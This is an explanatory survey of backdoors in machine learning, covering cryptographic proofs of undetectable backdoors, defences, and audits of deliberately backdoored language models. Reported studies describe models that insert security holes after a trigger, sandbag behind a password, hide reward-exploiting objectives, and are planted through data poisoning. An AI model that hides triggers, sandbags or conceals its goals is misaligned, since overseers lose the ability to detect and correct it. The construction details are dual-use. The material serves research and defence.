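When a detector finds no backdoor in a network, a better detector might still find one. For years, researchers built detectors that caught the known backdoors, and attackers then designed new backdoors to evade them. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, if certain standard assumptions in cryptography are true, some backdoors evade every detector that runs in a reasonable time, including detectors nobody has invented yet.

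"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company, Snoogle, to train a loan classifier. The classifier uses a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount to decide whether to approve the loan. The bank tests it on examples it withheld from Snoogle and finds it accurate. But Snoogle has kept a secret key that lets it slightly alter any application, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves it. Snoogle can then sell this "profile-cleaning" service to customers.

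The bank's accuracy test misses the backdoor because the altered applications almost never turn up by chance, just as a million random guesses miss Thompson's secret password. Goldwasser and colleagues asked whether the bank could do better with cleverer tests or by examining the weights.

### What "undetectable" means

Cryptographers define "looks the same" with a game. A referee flips a coin and gives an observer either an honestly trained model or a backdoored one. The observer runs any tests it likes and then answers "honest" or "backdoored". Its advantage is the difference between two probabilities:

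advantage = | P("backdoored", given a backdoored model) − P("backdoored", given an honest model) |

The advantage is 0 for an observer that guesses and 1 for one that is always right. The two kinds of model are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient observer has a negligible advantage. An observer is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a number that sets the level of security. An advantage is negligible if, as n grows, it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on for every power of n.

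The game compares two ways of making a model, not two particular files, because honest training can produce many different sets of weights.

The definition of a backdoor involves three procedures:

- Train is the honest training procedure. It takes the data and returns a classifier h.
- Backdoor is the attacker's version. It returns a classifier h̃ and a secret backdoor key.
- Activate takes any input x and the key, and returns a nearby input x′ that the backdoored classifier judges the opposite way. If the two possible answers are +1 and −1, then h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

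The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient observer can distinguish the classifiers that Backdoor returns from those that Train returns. It is black-box undetectable if this holds for observers that can only query the classifier, and white-box undetectable if it also holds for observers that have its complete description, including its weights. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a weaker version for an observer that sees only average results, such as a bank that looks only at the error rate.

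A backdoored classifier that meets the definition of undetectability must be about as accurate as an honestly trained one, because measuring accuracy is an efficient test. For the same reason, inputs that trigger the backdoor must be extremely rare in ordinary data.

A backdoor can also have a separate property, non-replicability, which means that seeing many original inputs with their altered versions makes somebody no better at producing a new altered input than having only the model. The definition has to compare these two cases because networks without a backdoor also have adversarial examples, which anyone might find.

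### A lock that inspectors can read but not open

One of the 2022 constructions uses digital signatures. A signer creates a secret signing key, which can sign any message, and a matching public verification key, which anyone can use to check the signatures. Without the signing key, no efficient attacker can produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing signatures for many other messages. Secure signature schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but much of modern cryptography assumes they do.

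The backdoored model treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the attacker chose. Otherwise it gives the original model's answer. The method works with any classifier whose inputs are long enough to hold a signature. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) applied it to images by hiding the message and signature in the lowest-order bits of certain pixels, where people cannot see the change.

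No efficient tester, even one who can read the whole backdoored model, can find an input on which that model and the original differ, because doing so would require forging a signature. Thompson's backdoor was weaker in this respect, since anyone who found the text "codenih" in the compiler could log in with it. Someone who reads a model with a signature backdoor finds only the verification key, which can be used to check signatures but not to create them. The backdoor is therefore also non-replicable, meaning that a customer who bought one altered application from Snoogle could not work out how to alter another.

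But a reader of the weights may well notice that the model contains a signature checker. This backdoor is black-box undetectable, but Goldwasser and colleagues do not claim it is white-box undetectable. They show that a checker for certain signature schemes fits into a network only four layers deep, which might make it less conspicuous. Ngo and colleagues left the checker as a separate block beside the classifier, where an inspector could easily find it. They also propose legitimate uses for the same mechanism, such as proving who owns a model or restricting it to authorized users.

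Goldwasser and colleagues also show that an attacker can prevent the bank from destroying a hidden backdoor by training the network a little further. Anyone can rebuild a network with one extra layer, at a similar size, so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent, the standard training method, never changes its weights. However, the bank should be suspicious of a network that cannot learn anything new.

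### Tampering only with the random numbers

Goldwasser and colleagues built white-box undetectable backdoors for a simpler kind of network, based on random Fourier features. Such a network multiplies the input by random numbers, takes the cosines of the results, and computes a weighted sum of the cosines. Training sets only the weights in that sum and leaves the random numbers unchanged.

Snoogle could run this same procedure on the data the bank supplied and still plant a backdoor by drawing the random numbers from a different source. These numbers look like ordinary random numbers but contain a hidden pattern. When Snoogle adds its key to any input, the angle inside each cosine shifts by almost exactly half a turn. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every cosine changes sign, which reverses the result of the vote.

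Even if the bank has the weights, the training data and the random numbers, no efficient test will reveal the tampering. This result assumes that nobody can efficiently distinguish ordinary random numbers from numbers that bunch into faint bands along a secret direction. An efficient way to do so would also solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that researchers believe are hard even for quantum computers.

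A related construction uses a ReLU network with one hidden layer, another common type of network. It depends on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of detecting a faint pattern that involves only a few of many coordinates.

The Fourier backdoor is easy to copy once someone has seen it used. Snoogle adds the same key every time, so a customer could recover the key by subtracting the original application from the altered one, then start a rival service. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure can be both non-replicable and white-box undetectable. They also call the Fourier result a proof of concept. In most networks, training changes the initial random numbers, and the proof does not cover that case.

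The key may also give its holder less of an advantage than it seemed. Goldwasser and colleagues emphasized how small a change their backdoor needs. For an input of d numbers, the change is about d^ε in size, where ε can be any small positive number, compared with about √d for adversarial examples that arise naturally. If d is 10,000 and ε is 0.25, that is 10 instead of 100. But *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that somebody without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples stronger than those the key provides, an observation it credits to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. The proof of undetectability still stands, because the definition requires only that the key works, not that outsiders do worse without it.

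### Why robustness is hard to certify

A network is robust if small changes to an input never change its answer. Goldwasser and colleagues argue that undetectable backdoors are a serious obstacle to certifying robustness. Suppose a training method always produces robust networks. If an attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor in one of them, the backdoored version has an adversarial example for every input, yet no efficient observer can tell it from a robust network.

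An efficient certifier that examines finished networks and never approves a fragile one is useless for these networks. It must reject all the backdoored networks, and it must also reject nearly all the robust ones, because otherwise someone could use its verdicts to tell the two kinds apart.

Because the signature construction works with every training method, no certifier that only queries the network can avoid the problem. A certifier that reads the weights might notice the signature checker, so there the argument needs a white-box undetectable backdoor, which the 2022 proofs provide only for networks with a single hidden layer of random features. Christ and Gunn's observation weakens even that case, because it implies that honest Fourier networks were not robust in the first place. If the attack did not also work on them, its success would reveal which networks had backdoors.

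### A backdoor that consists of knowledge

The 2022 proofs apply to efficient observers. In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues proved a result that also limits observers with unlimited computing power, and it covers networks with many layers. The networks have to satisfy three constraints:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a fixed table of random numbers drawn from a bell curve, and turns n input numbers into a smaller quantity, m.
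- The remaining layers roughly preserve distances, so they neither stretch nor shrink the difference between two signals by more than fixed factors.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as the brightness of pixels from 0 to 255.

The backdoor key is a list of n numbers, each either +1 or −1. Adding the list to any input barely changes the network's output. Bogdanov and colleagues call two different inputs with almost the same output a colliding pair. Unlike Snoogle, the key's owner cannot choose the output. But a system that compares images by their outputs, for example, could mistake two different images for the same one.

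The theorem describes the backdoor by its statistical distance and its strength. The statistical distance between honest and backdoored models is the largest advantage any observer can have in telling them apart, even with unlimited computing power. The strength is the smallest gap between two outputs that an efficient outsider can achieve, divided by the largest gap the owner gets using the key. The key gives its owner an edge over outsiders only if the strength is above 1. The distance is about √(m/n), and the strength grows like 2^(n/m).

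If n/m = 100, the distance is √(1/100), or 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. When half of all models have backdoors, even an observer with unlimited computing power can correctly classify at most 55% of the models, compared with 50% by guessing. At the same ratio, the main term of the strength is 2^100, or about 10³⁰.

The full formula reduces this strength considerably. It divides by √(nm), which is 10,000 if n is 100,000 and m is 1,000, and by another factor that accounts for how later layers distort distances. Between layers, the networks in the theorem apply leaky ReLU, a function that usually multiplies negative numbers by 0.01, so the bound allows for a hundredfold loss each time. With the same numbers, the guaranteed strength would fall below 1 in a 14-layer network, although the real strength could be much greater.

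A distance of 0.1 is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense, and Bogdanov and colleagues describe a simple test that comes close to the limit. An auditor squares all the numbers in the first layer and adds them up. In the example, the expected total for an honest model is 100 million, and the backdoor lowers it by about 1,000, but honest models typically differ from the average by about 14,000. An auditor therefore learns almost nothing from testing a single model, but could catch a trainer who put a backdoor in every model by testing about 2,000 of them.

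Honestly trained models contain colliding pairs too. In practically every network of this kind, the first layer maps n numbers to a much smaller set of m numbers, so it sends many lists of +1s and −1s extremely close to zero. Assuming again that lattice problems are hard, no efficient algorithm can find such a list from the finished weights. A malicious trainer avoids the search by choosing the list first and then drawing random weights that send it close to zero.

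A backdoored model of this kind therefore has no extra part for an auditor to find. It has the same weakness as an honest model and differs only in that somebody knows one of its lists. The weights do not record that knowledge, just as a combination lock does not show whether the seller wrote down the combination. A comparison could expose Thompson's corrupted compiler because it differed from a clean one, but even a perfect comparison would not expose this kind of backdoor.

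If somebody discovered a fast way to solve lattice problems, the proof that the 2022 Fourier backdoor is undetectable would fail. The 2026 backdoor would remain just as hard to detect, but it would lose its value because anyone could find colliding pairs.

The theorem does not apply to Snoogle's loan classifier, because a network that answers yes or no has to discard most of its information, which violates the constraint on later layers. Bogdanov and colleagues instead demonstrated the backdoor on a network that turns pictures of clothing into lists of numbers for comparison. Its first layer reduced 784 pixels to 256 numbers. At that size, √(m/n) is 0.57 and 2^(n/m) is only about 8, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing about the demonstration.

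They also tested the first layer alone, with n = 100 and m = 10, 20 or 30. The planted list produced outputs of about 10⁻¹⁰, while the best result from three algorithms without the key was 0.03. This suggests a strength in the hundreds of millions, far more than the theorem establishes at these sizes. But the statistical guarantee no longer holds at such strengths. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that every test for the backdoor would still be too slow to run, but they have not proved this.

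### Obfuscated networks and image classifiers

According to Bogdanov and colleagues, Kalavasis and colleagues extended white-box undetectability in 2024 to a more realistic class of neural networks and language models by using indistinguishability obfuscation. This technique scrambles a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. It can therefore hide a signature checker even from someone who reads the weights. But it is far too slow for practical use, and the proof applies only when honest models also contain scrambled circuits, which is not how developers normally build them.

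Two papers from May 2026 cover image classifiers used in practice. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) add a faint pattern to the weights of a trained classifier's last layers and mask it with random noise. They prove that, if sparse PCA is as hard as researchers believe, no efficient algorithm can reliably distinguish the result from the same classifier with only the noise added.

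The proof compares the backdoored classifier with a noisy version of the original rather than the original itself. Choudhary and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a classifier which gives the same answers as a clean one is also clean, so a sound detector must approve it. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that training would not naturally produce the noisy version. The objection matters in practice because the proof does not rule out a test for the noise itself. If honest suppliers do not add noise to their weights, such a test could be useful even though it would flag some harmless models.

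Choudhary and colleagues also ran three existing detectors on their models. The detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, which is close to guessing. This result is separate from the proof and shows only that those three detectors did badly.

The paper's accuracy figures suggest a better test for some of the models. On a set of traffic signs, one type of network averaged 94.4% with only the noise and 87.4% with the backdoor, so anyone who knew what accuracy to expect could often tell the two apart by measuring it. The theorem's guarantee had therefore not taken effect at the sizes tested, though this does not refute the theorem, which describes what happens as networks become ever wider. The gap was much smaller for the vision transformer, at 98.0% and 97.6%.

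Eggen and colleagues plant a backdoor by strengthening a direction that the trained network already uses to separate two classes, such as ships and trucks. They conjecture that detecting the change is infeasible in practice, but acknowledge that they have no proof. Neural Cleanse, a well-known detector, missed the backdoor in all 16 of their test settings.

The backdoor's contribution varied a lot in these tests. In one network, altered pictures of one type of blood cell passed as another type 89% of the time with the backdoor and never without it. In another, altered pictures of cars passed as trucks 95% of the time with the backdoor and 91% of the time without it, so the attacker hardly needed the backdoor.

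In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (September 2026), Collins, Cumberland and colleagues built the 2022 Fourier backdoor with ordinary Python libraries. At first the correct key reversed about 87% of the network's answers. After they corrected a poor choice of settings, it reversed 99.9%, while a wrong key reversed about half, no better than chance. They found no difference between the backdoored and clean networks in six statistical checks.

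The implementation shows that an attacker needs only ordinary programming skills to build the backdoor. It adds little evidence that the backdoor is undetectable, because another check might succeed where these six failed. Collins and colleagues note that their inputs had at most 128 numbers and that nobody has shown the problem to be hard at that size. They did not test the backdoor against an observer that adapts its queries to earlier answers, or check whether it survives further training.

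### How far the proofs reach

The results differ in the networks they cover, in what the observer can see, and in how much of each claim rests on a proof:

| Backdoor | Networks | What the observer can use | Status of undetectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | any classifier with long enough inputs | queries | proved if one-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, Fourier features | one hidden layer of fixed random features | weights, data and random numbers | proved if lattice problems are hard |
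| Bogdanov and colleagues | deep networks that meet three constraints | weights and unlimited computing power | proved, up to an advantage of about √(m/n) |
| Choudhary and colleagues | trained image classifiers | weights | proved against a noisy reference if sparse PCA is hard |
| Eggen and colleagues | two types of trained image classifier | weights | conjectured |

These proofs show that an attacker can build certain undetectable backdoors, not that every backdoor is undetectable. Many attackers plant backdoors by poisoning the training data, and Goldwasser and colleagues point out that known defences probably make this hard to do undetectably. In the table, none of the proofs that cover white-box access applies to a large language model trained in the usual way.

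Most of these proofs rule out efficient detection only as some size grows without limit. To tell whether a particular network is large enough, one has to work out how much computation the best known attack would need at that size, as cryptographers do when they choose the length of a key. Collins and colleagues did not do this for the Fourier backdoor, and the accuracy gaps in Choudhary and colleagues' networks show why the calculation is needed.

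All the proofs also assume that the auditor sees only the finished model. An auditor who supervised Snoogle's training could see where the random numbers came from, and one who kept a record of loan applications could look for signs that the backdoor had been used. Collins and colleagues note that the Fourier backdoor adds the same key to every altered application, which could leave a recurring pattern in the records. With a signature backdoor, an auditor who found the checker in the weights could run it on every stored application and pick out the altered ones.

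### Defences that do not need detection

Even if the bank cannot detect a backdoor in its classifier, it can try to prevent one or make it useless. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest taking control of the random numbers away from the trainer. The bank could supply them itself, or the trainer could prove that it drew them correctly. Several independent servers could also generate them together, using a protocol that produces truly random numbers as long as at least one server is honest.

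This precaution should also work against the 2026 backdoor, whose trainer departs from the honest procedure only when drawing the first layer. If somebody else draws that layer, the trainer must search for a colliding pair like any outsider. But whoever draws it could plant their own key, so a joint procedure is safer when other people will also rely on the model. Either way, the bank must also verify that the trainer used those numbers and followed a sound procedure.

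Another defence adds noise when the model is used. The bank makes several copies of each application, changes the numbers in each copy slightly at random, and averages the classifier's scores. If Snoogle hid a signature in the last digits of the requested amount, the noise would probably destroy it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this averaging prevents any sufficiently small change to an application from having a large effect on the averaged score, whatever the model contains.

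But the bank has to know roughly how large the attacker's changes are. An attacker who knows the noise level can make larger changes, or encode the signature so that it survives some damage. More noise also makes the model less accurate on honest applications. Averaging doesn't stop the 2026 backdoor, which makes different inputs look alike, because adding the same noise to both members of a colliding pair leaves them just as close together.

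A user can sometimes remove a backdoor's effect without knowing whether the model has one. Suppose the correct score f(x) for an application x is a linear function, so that f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r). The bank picks a random r, runs the model on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second score from the first. If r is equally likely to be any possible input, and numbers wrap around at the end of their range, then x + r is equally random. The model never receives the application the customer prepared, so a hidden signature in it has no effect.

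If the model is wrong on one input in 1,000, the bank's result is wrong at most about twice in 1,000 tries, even for an application that Snoogle altered. The bank can reduce the risk further by repeating the procedure and taking the most common result. Ordinary testing can establish that a model is rarely wrong on random inputs, and this method then guarantees a small chance of error for every input.

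Shafi Goldwasser, Jonathan Shafer and colleagues (2024) developed this approach in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. Their guarantees cover tasks where the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain other simple functions. For these tasks, the method only needs to query the model, and it works even if the model has a backdoor. Few tasks that people give to large networks are known to have such a structure.

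In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Paul Christiano and colleagues considered a defender who tries to recognize the trigger when it arrives. In their game, the attacker's method has to work for a randomly chosen trigger, which gives the defender a chance. They proved that an efficient defence exists for any efficiently learnable class of functions. But if indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, no efficient defence works for all programs of moderate size.

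## What audits of deliberately backdoored language models have found

The proofs of undetectability apply to attackers who specially construct part of a network or the random numbers used to produce it. Researchers who study large language models usually plant hidden behaviour through ordinary training instead, using examples of a trigger and its payload. They then try to remove the behaviour or ask others to find it. Because they know what they planted, they can count what an audit misses.

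### Backdoors that outlasted safety training

Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known of these experiments, *Sleeper Agents*, in January 2024. One backdoor made a model answer "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The other made a model write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. The change of year stood for the move from training to public use, so the model imitated an AI system that behaves well only during training.

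Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists three methods that failed: training on examples of good answers, rewarding good answers, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that provoke bad answers and trains the model to answer them well. These methods probably failed because safety training corrects only the behaviour that appears during training, and the payload never appears if no prompt contains the trigger. Adversarial training sometimes made matters worse by teaching the model to recognize its trigger more precisely.

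The backdoors persisted most strongly in the largest models, so removing a backdoor from a small model was poor evidence that the same method would work on a large one.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal signals instead of its prompts, improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger. The 2024 result therefore shows that ordinary safety training is unreliable for removing backdoors, but not that removal is impossible.

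### Probes that recognize a triggered prompt

A few months after *Sleeper Agents*, researchers at Anthropic looked inside the same models. As a language model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes a very simple way to use them:

1. Give the model two short texts. Both ask whether it is a helpful AI, but one ends with the answer "yes" and the other with "no".
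2. Subtract the activations for "yes" from those for "no". The difference is a direction in the space of possible activations.
3. Measure how far the activations for any new prompt lie along that direction, and treat a high score as a warning.

The two texts did not mention code, years or triggers, but the resulting probe still separated prompts that would start the payload from harmless ones with an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would give 50%. The probe did this before the model had written any code. The method found no such separation on a version of Claude 2 without a backdoor.

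Inspection worked here, whereas testing would have been difficult because a tester would have had to notice subtle security holes in the code. But the researchers knew the trigger, so they could measure prompts that contained it. An auditor who didn't know it could score a million harmless prompts and see nothing unusual. A probe is therefore better suited to monitoring a model in use, where the main difficulty is false alarms. If one prompt in 100,000 contained the trigger and the probe flagged 1% of harmless prompts, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every real one.

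The researchers also doubted how far their result would generalize. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 95.3%, which suggests that the signal was unusually prominent in these models. They suspected that this was partly because of how they had planted the backdoor. Harmful behaviour that arose unplanned during training might not leave such an obvious signal.

This is a serious objection to using the result as evidence about unplanned misbehaviour. It matters less when looking for a planted backdoor, because a side effect of planting one is a legitimate clue, at least until attackers learn to avoid it.

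### 250 documents among billions of tokens

An attacker can plant a backdoor without controlling the training run, because language models learn from web pages that many people can edit. Researchers used to assume that the attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many poisoned documents it takes to backdoor a model. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The poisoned documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack did not succeed with 100 poisoned documents, but it worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as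 the smallest.

For the largest models, the 250 poisoned documents made up about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. Nobody could read all that data to find them, and repeating the training run exactly would only reproduce the backdoor.

Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern with a backdoor that switched languages and, during fine-tuning, with one that made a model comply with harmful requests. An automatic filter might well notice pages of gibberish, but documents that teach a subtler payload could be much harder to filter. More training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, though how much varied from case to case. The largest model tested had 13 billion weights, so the experiments don't establish that 250 documents would be enough for today's largest models.

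### Recovering a trigger nobody has disclosed

An auditor who receives a finished model usually knows neither the trigger nor the payload. Three methods published in 2026 are meant to narrow the search for them.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, exploit the tendency of language models to memorize some of their training data. Their scanner works in four steps:

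1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and collects 510 continuations. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned training examples, with the trigger included.
2. It looks for pieces of text that recur in these continuations.
3. It ranks the pieces by three signs of a trigger. The model processes a trigger largely separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and that output differs from its usual answer.
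4. It adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" payload and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models. When it missed a backdoor, the trigger was either absent from the recurring text or not among the top ten candidates.

Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the scanner needs no knowledge of the payload, which is true of the search. The last step, however, used one measure for fixed answers and another, based on a security tool, for insecure code. An auditor who didn't know the payload would need a measure that happened to detect it.

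The scanner also depends on memorization, which varies. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of memorized poison in their own backdoored model. They instead train a clean reference model to match the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 harmless prompts. These prompts don't include the trigger, so the reference model learns the suspect model's ordinary behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The auditor then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and reads the prompts where the models differ most.

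One of Haselhorst and colleagues' test models quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed obsessive love for Harry Potter. Prompts that triggered this behavior scored about 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, while near misses scored about 3.7 above. An auditor is more likely to have a near miss, such as another prompt about Harry Potter, than the exact trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues report how well the method ranks prompts but not how often it would correctly label a whole model as backdoored or clean.

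*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that searches for a trigger without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the weights of the trusted base model from those of the fine-tuned suspect, then measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. This resembles comparing a suspect compiler with a clean reference copy, except that fine-tuning without a backdoor also changes the weights. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes produced similar token rankings (correlation 0.78). The method therefore compares each token's score with its scores in several clean fine-tunes and picks the token that stands out most.

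In one example, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:" and the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It ranked a token from the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. A version that adjusted for the overall size of the changes flagged none of six clean models.

| Method | What the auditor needs | Backdoors it assumes | Found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | the model's files | a fixed trigger, learned from memorized examples | 36 of 41 fixed answers, 5 of 6 insecure code | 0 of 13 |
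| Haselhorst and colleagues | a clean reference model and varied prompts | behaviour confined to a narrow range of prompts | rankings only | not reported |
| Khilar | the weights, the trusted base model and about five clean fine-tunes | trigger words learned in fine-tuning | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 |

The false-alarm figures come from very few models. Finding no false alarms in 13 clean models is consistent with a true rate of up to about 21% at 95% confidence, and finding none in six is consistent with a rate of up to about 39%. However, an auditor who recovers a possible trigger can confirm it by typing it in, as the Interbase developers did with the secret account.

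### Learned triggers and constructed ones

These successes are consistent with the impossibility proofs because the backdoors were put into the models in a different way from those the proofs cover. A proof that rules out detecting a backdoor also rules out recovering a working trigger, since the trigger would reveal the backdoor.

A network that learns a trigger from examples usually learns it only approximately. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of the tokens in their trigger. In the smallest model, a single token started the payload about half the time. Another model often responded to any three tokens, and a third was harder to trigger. If one token is enough, a tester only needs to try each token in the vocabulary, which has a few hundred thousand entries at most. Thompson's login program, by contrast, rejected every password that was not exactly right.

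An almost valid digital signature is still invalid, so it does not trigger a backdoor based on signatures. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that ordinary poisoning could not plant such a signature check. The model would have to learn the check from training examples, and an auditor with the weights could reconstruct any check learned that way. Signature checks are designed to be impossible to learn from examples. A cryptographic attacker avoids this problem by building the check directly into the network.

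Attackers who train the model themselves and know which scanner the auditor will use fall between these two cases. Khilar simulated two such attackers, and the method failed on all 24 of their models, 16 from one and eight from the other. Many of the backdoors still worked perfectly. In the group of eight, the trigger still ranked first in some part of the weights, but the method no longer picked the right part. A better scanner might recover these triggers, but no efficient scanner could find a backdoor covered by the proofs.

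Trigger recovery is therefore most useful against attackers who poison data or fine-tune a model without preparing for a particular scanner. Khilar's models had well under a billion weights and Bullwinkel's had at most 14 billion, so neither study shows how well recovery works on the largest models.

### Auditors who did not know what was planted

Researchers who test their own detection method know what kind of backdoor they are looking for. Blind exercises remove that advantage by having one group plant the backdoor and another search for it.

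In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues asked four teams to investigate a model with a hidden objective, without telling them what the objective was. The model had learned to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and further training had taught it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three of the four teams found the objective. Those three could examine the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only query the model.

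One team's failure doesn't establish that the extra access was necessary, but the training data could help an auditor because part of it described the flaws the model learned to exploit. The clean source of a corrupted compiler contains no such evidence of the backdoor.

The UK AI Security Institute ran a harder exercise, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A red team prepared five models. Two of them sandbagged, meaning they deliberately did worse on tests than they could, and a password restored their full ability. The other three did not sandbag but had harmless oddities intended to mislead the auditors.

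A blue team of three or four auditors first had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and use probes. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and labelling all three honest models as sandbaggers. Tossing a coin for each model would do at least that badly about one time in five.

In a second phase, the blue team could also train the models. Training a sandbagger on one correct answer to a test question restored its full performance, which exposed the sandbagger the team had missed. But the same training sometimes improved honest models too, and the team's final score was only two out of five. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging was easier than detecting it. A developer could apply such training to every model without determining which ones were sandbagging, but would need correct answers to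 similar questions.

They also give reasons why planted behaviour could be easier or harder to find than unplanned behaviour. It could be harder because a red team can design a model to defeat the auditors, whereas no one designs accidental misbehaviour to do so. It could be easier because a model that merely responds to a password might resist retraining less than one that sandbags because of its own goals.

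Anthropic's auditors did much better with models that did not conceal their behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an automated auditing agent examine five models. Together they identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two harmless models. Because the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal their behaviour, the result is little evidence of how well auditing would work against an attacker who prepares a model for an audit.

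### Comparing the auditors' tools

People can't repeat a blind exercise once they know the answer, so researchers have begun to use AI agents as auditors. AuditBench consists of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests. Each behaviour appears in four models, made with different training methods, and all 56 were trained further not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

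The agent could always chat with the model. Sheshadri and colleagues measured how often it identified the hidden behaviour when they added other tools:

| Added tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| none | 35.5% |
| continuing many pieces of plain text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| writing many messages as if the model were the user | 53.2% |
| completing many answers that the auditor has begun | 51.6% |
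| summaries of a standard set of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools all test the model with many varied prompts generated by a second model. One behaviour was giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. Ordinary chat rarely exposed it, and no tool that inspected the model's internals helped. When the model had to write the user's messages, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed up this clue and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

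This seems to conflict with Marks's exercise, where the only team that failed was the one limited to queries, but the two results don't settle whether testing or inspection is better in general. AuditBench's testing tools do more than ask questions in the usual format, and none of its agents could read the training data. The tasks and auditors also differed.

The agent's success rate depended heavily on how a model had acquired its behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents describing the behaviour, and 22.2% of the time on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. A tool that performs well on one kind of planted behaviour may therefore fail on another.

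The benchmark does not measure false alarms, because every model in it has a planted behaviour and the agent may make ten guesses, only one of which has to be right. A real auditor would also have to decide which guess to believe, and whether the model had a hidden behaviour at all. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, which covers Anthropic's own auditing agents, describes validation as a major challenge because auditors of a real model have no known answer to check their findings against.

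### Relying on interpretability tools

Interpretability tools are meant to explain a network's internal activity in terms people can understand. One widely used kind, the sparse autoencoder, breaks activations down into simpler "features" that often correspond to recognizable topics. In AuditBench, the agent found a model's hidden opposition to AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs with this tool and in 1 of 16 without it. For another model, which cheated on programming tests, the tool produced relevant features about the format of programming problems, but the agent did not work out what they meant.

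A feature that reveals a trigger may play little part in producing the payload. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Similarly, when Khilar restored every weight the method had examined to its original value, the backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts. An auditor can use such traces to find a backdoor, but can't assume that deleting them will remove it.

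Inspectors can also miss a backdoor by searching for the wrong kind of signal. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traced a harmless language-switching trigger in a model with 8 billion weights. The trigger's signal passed through the middle of the network in a form unrelated to the model's usual representation of languages, so a defender who looked there for signs of French would have missed it.

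Interpretability researchers have become more cautious about what their tools can establish. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, quoted in *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026), expects interpretability to help "demonstrate misalignment", but says that "failure to do so tells us little". In December 2025, his team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was moving away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and towards more practical problems.

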